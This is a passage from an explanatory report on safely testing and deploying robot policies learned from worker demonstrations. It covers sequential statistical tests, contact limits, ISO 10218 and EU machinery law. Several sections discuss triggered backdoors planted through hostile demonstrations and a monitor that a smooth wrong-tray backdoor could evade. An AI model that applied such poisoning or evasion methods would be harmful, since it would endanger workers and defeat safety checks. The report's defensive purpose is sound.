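The company can save robot time by stopping a test as soon as the answer is clear, but only with a statistical method designed for early stopping. Suppose an engineer runs an ordinary significance test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result. If the two policies are equally good, the engineer will wrongly declare a difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

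Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed STEP, a test that lets an evaluator check the results repeatedly as trials proceed. The evaluator sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the test either identifies the better policy or continues with another pair. If the evidence is still too weak at the maximum, the test ends without a conclusion. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind, but it works only when each trial is scored as a success or a failure.

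A newer test, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit, such as the share of steps that the robot completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running measure of evidence $X$, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_n=\big(1+\xi\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big)\,X_{n-1}$$

In trial $n$ at the cell, $r_{1,n}$ would be the safeguarded policy's score, from 0 to 1, and $r_{0,n}$ the plain policy's. The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts, and the method adjusts it using earlier trials. If the safeguarded policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore check $X$ after every pair and stop when it reaches 20.

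Suppose $\xi$ stays at 0.5 and the score is 1 for using the right tray despite the trigger. Each time the safeguarded policy succeeds and the plain one fails, $X$ grows by half, so eight such pairs in a row raise it to 25.6 and end the test. If one pair has the opposite result, $X$ halves, and the safeguarded policy needs ten wins in total to end the test. Pairs with equal scores leave $X$ unchanged.

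Snyder and colleagues applied these methods to existing results from five tasks on physical robots, where a fixed plan required 500 trials. STEP needed 376 trials using only success or failure, and N-SCORE needed 286 using partial credit. N-SCORE needed 388 when it also used only success or failure, so its advantage over STEP came from the finer scores. An older sequential method needed only 260 with partial credit. On one of the five tasks, none of the methods gave a conclusive result.

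Partial credit is suitable for comparing ordinary work, but it can be misleading in a safety test. A robot that completes five of six steps and then drops the part on someone's hand would score 0.83. The company should score dangerous events separately, as it does for harm-weighted failures.

Both tests assume that trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. If the plain policy runs in the morning and the safeguarded one in the afternoon, different lighting could change the result. The tester should run the two policies in random order from comparable layouts, with blind scoring as in the admission test.

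### Bringing the robot near people

No policy trained on a hostile tester's recordings should leave the guarded area, even if it passed the tests. The safeguarded policy trained on the ten workers' recordings is the one that goes to the shared floor.

Completing 300 trials without a failure would be a strong result for an arm behind guards, but the true failure rate could still be just under 1%. On a shared floor, where the arm performs 480 cycles in an eight-hour shift, that rate would mean almost five failures per shift. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, or 208 days of testing around the clock. Rollouts alone can't show that the robot is safe beside people, so their protection has to come from limits on speed and force that apply whatever the policy does.

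ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is an international safety standard for industrial robots. Its second part covers robot cells from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal, according to Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025). The Robot Report notes that the new edition also includes the requirements for collaborative robots formerly in TS 15066.

According to the safety consultancy IBF Solutions, the second part contains limits for quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a hand or another body part so that the person can't pull away, and for transient contact, in which it pushes a body part that can move away. Force limits matter most for broad contact, such as with a padded arm, and pressure limits matter most for contact with sharp edges on tools or workpieces.

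A robot's learned policy determines how the arm holds a part, and therefore which surface could hit a worker. Contact with the rounded side of a bracket may be harmless, while the same force through its corner may exceed the pressure limit. The company should measure contact with each part held in the worst position the gripper allows, as well as in the position the workers demonstrated.

In the first sessions with people, the robot should run at reduced speed with one briefed volunteer at a time, and a colleague should stand at the emergency stop. The safety officer records every protective stop, unexpected contact and near miss, and asks the volunteer whether the arm's movements were easy to anticipate. After an agreed number of hours without a serious event, the speed can rise in steps up to the limit from the risk assessment.

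A monitor can watch for failures that the tests missed. Agia describes one that checks whether the policy's successive plans agree with each other and whether the task is making progress. It needs no examples of failure. The first check could miss a backdoor that makes the robot move a part smoothly to the wrong tray, because the plans would agree. The second is more likely to catch it if the monitor is given the correct tray.

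### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Most of its technical requirements fall on the manufacturer, but a company can also use them to decide what to require of a robot that learns on its premises.

| Subject | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Corruption | Protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption |
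| Tampering | Collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to the software or its configuration |
| Learning | Prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes by operators during the learning phase |
| Movement | Keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space |
| Correction | Make it possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine to keep it safe |
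| Records | Keep logs of interventions and safety software versions for five years, and data on software-based safety decisions for one year |

The risk assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee as the machine changes in the ways it is intended to. Where people and machines share a space, the design has to address psychological stress as well as dangerous contact.

The regulation is stricter when machine learning performs the safety function itself. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must then assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If the cell's arm relies on a conventional controller for its speed and force limits, the learned sorting policy probably doesn't trigger this rule. A safety shield that keeps learning from workers' demonstrations might trigger it. It is less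 clear whether "self-evolving" covers a shield that the company trains once and freezes.

In July 2026, the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves the technical rules for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write these rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, and that much depends on the details the Commission has yet to write. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for systems that evaluate workers to 2 December 2027.

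The AI Act's rules on training data could one day apply to demonstrations, but they may cover few workplace robots. According to a UK government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), machinery counts as high-risk only if its AI serves as a safety component and the product is already on the regulation's list for outside assessment. Safety components include AI whose failure could endanger people, but not AI that only automates work or improves performance. The list has no general entry for robot arms, and the UK government expects relatively few products to qualify at present.

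The regulation's provisions on corruption and learning leave most of the questions about demonstrators to the company. They set out what must not happen to the machine, but they don't specify who may teach it, how to check that person's recordings, or how many good recordings a filter may reject. The regulation also requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by "third parties" and foreseeable human errors, but an employee's deliberately bad demonstrations may count as neither. The rule on changes during the learning phase comes closest to covering them, but it applies only if the result could be hazardous, so a robot that puts good parts in the scrap tray might break no safety rule.

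The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect robot safety, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. File protection of this kind helps against an intruder who edits recordings, but it would not stop a worker with a valid login from tampering with the physical setup, for example with tape.

### Testing again after each round of learning

A passed test applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. The company should keep that version unchanged while it is in use, collect new demonstrations separately, and install an update only after it has passed its own tests. A robot that changed its policy during a shift would be running an untested version. Li and colleagues list a related danger, that corrupted memories can cause repeated unsafe behaviour in robots that store their own experiences.

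How much to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New recordings of the same task | Filter checks on the new recordings, ordinary rollouts and rollouts with known triggers |
| A new demonstrator | The same, plus the admission test and that worker's false rejection rate |
| New filter settings | The test with hostile demonstrators |
| A new task, part or tool | The risk assessment, the contact measurements and every stage of testing |
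| A new pretrained model | Every stage, plus the checks on the supplier |

A new task may also change the company's legal position. According to the certification firm Nemko, in Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation*, anyone who modifies a machine in a way that its manufacturer did not foresee and that affects its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations, including a full conformity assessment. Teaching an arm to sort a new shape of washer is unlikely to count, but teaching it to handle knives might. The company should ask the manufacturer in writing which kinds of learning the original assessment covers.

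Small losses can add up over many updates. If each new policy can pass while being up to 3 percentage points worse than the last, ten updates could lower the success rate by 30 points. The company should therefore compare every update with the first approved policy as well as the current one, and keep an approved version ready to restore.

The tests also become less informative with reuse, because engineers who have seen the hostile testers' recordings will adjust the filter to catch those recordings. The auditor can hold back half of the recordings for later rounds and recruit new testers every year, preferably including someone who has worked on the filter.

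Testing new recordings of a familiar task takes about 3.4 hours, for 110 ordinary rollouts and 93 with one known trigger. The company can do this once a month but not every day, so it should group demonstrations into monthly batches. If it finds a dangerous fault between batches, it should stop the arm or return to an earlier approved version that doesn't have the fault, instead of deploying an untested correction.
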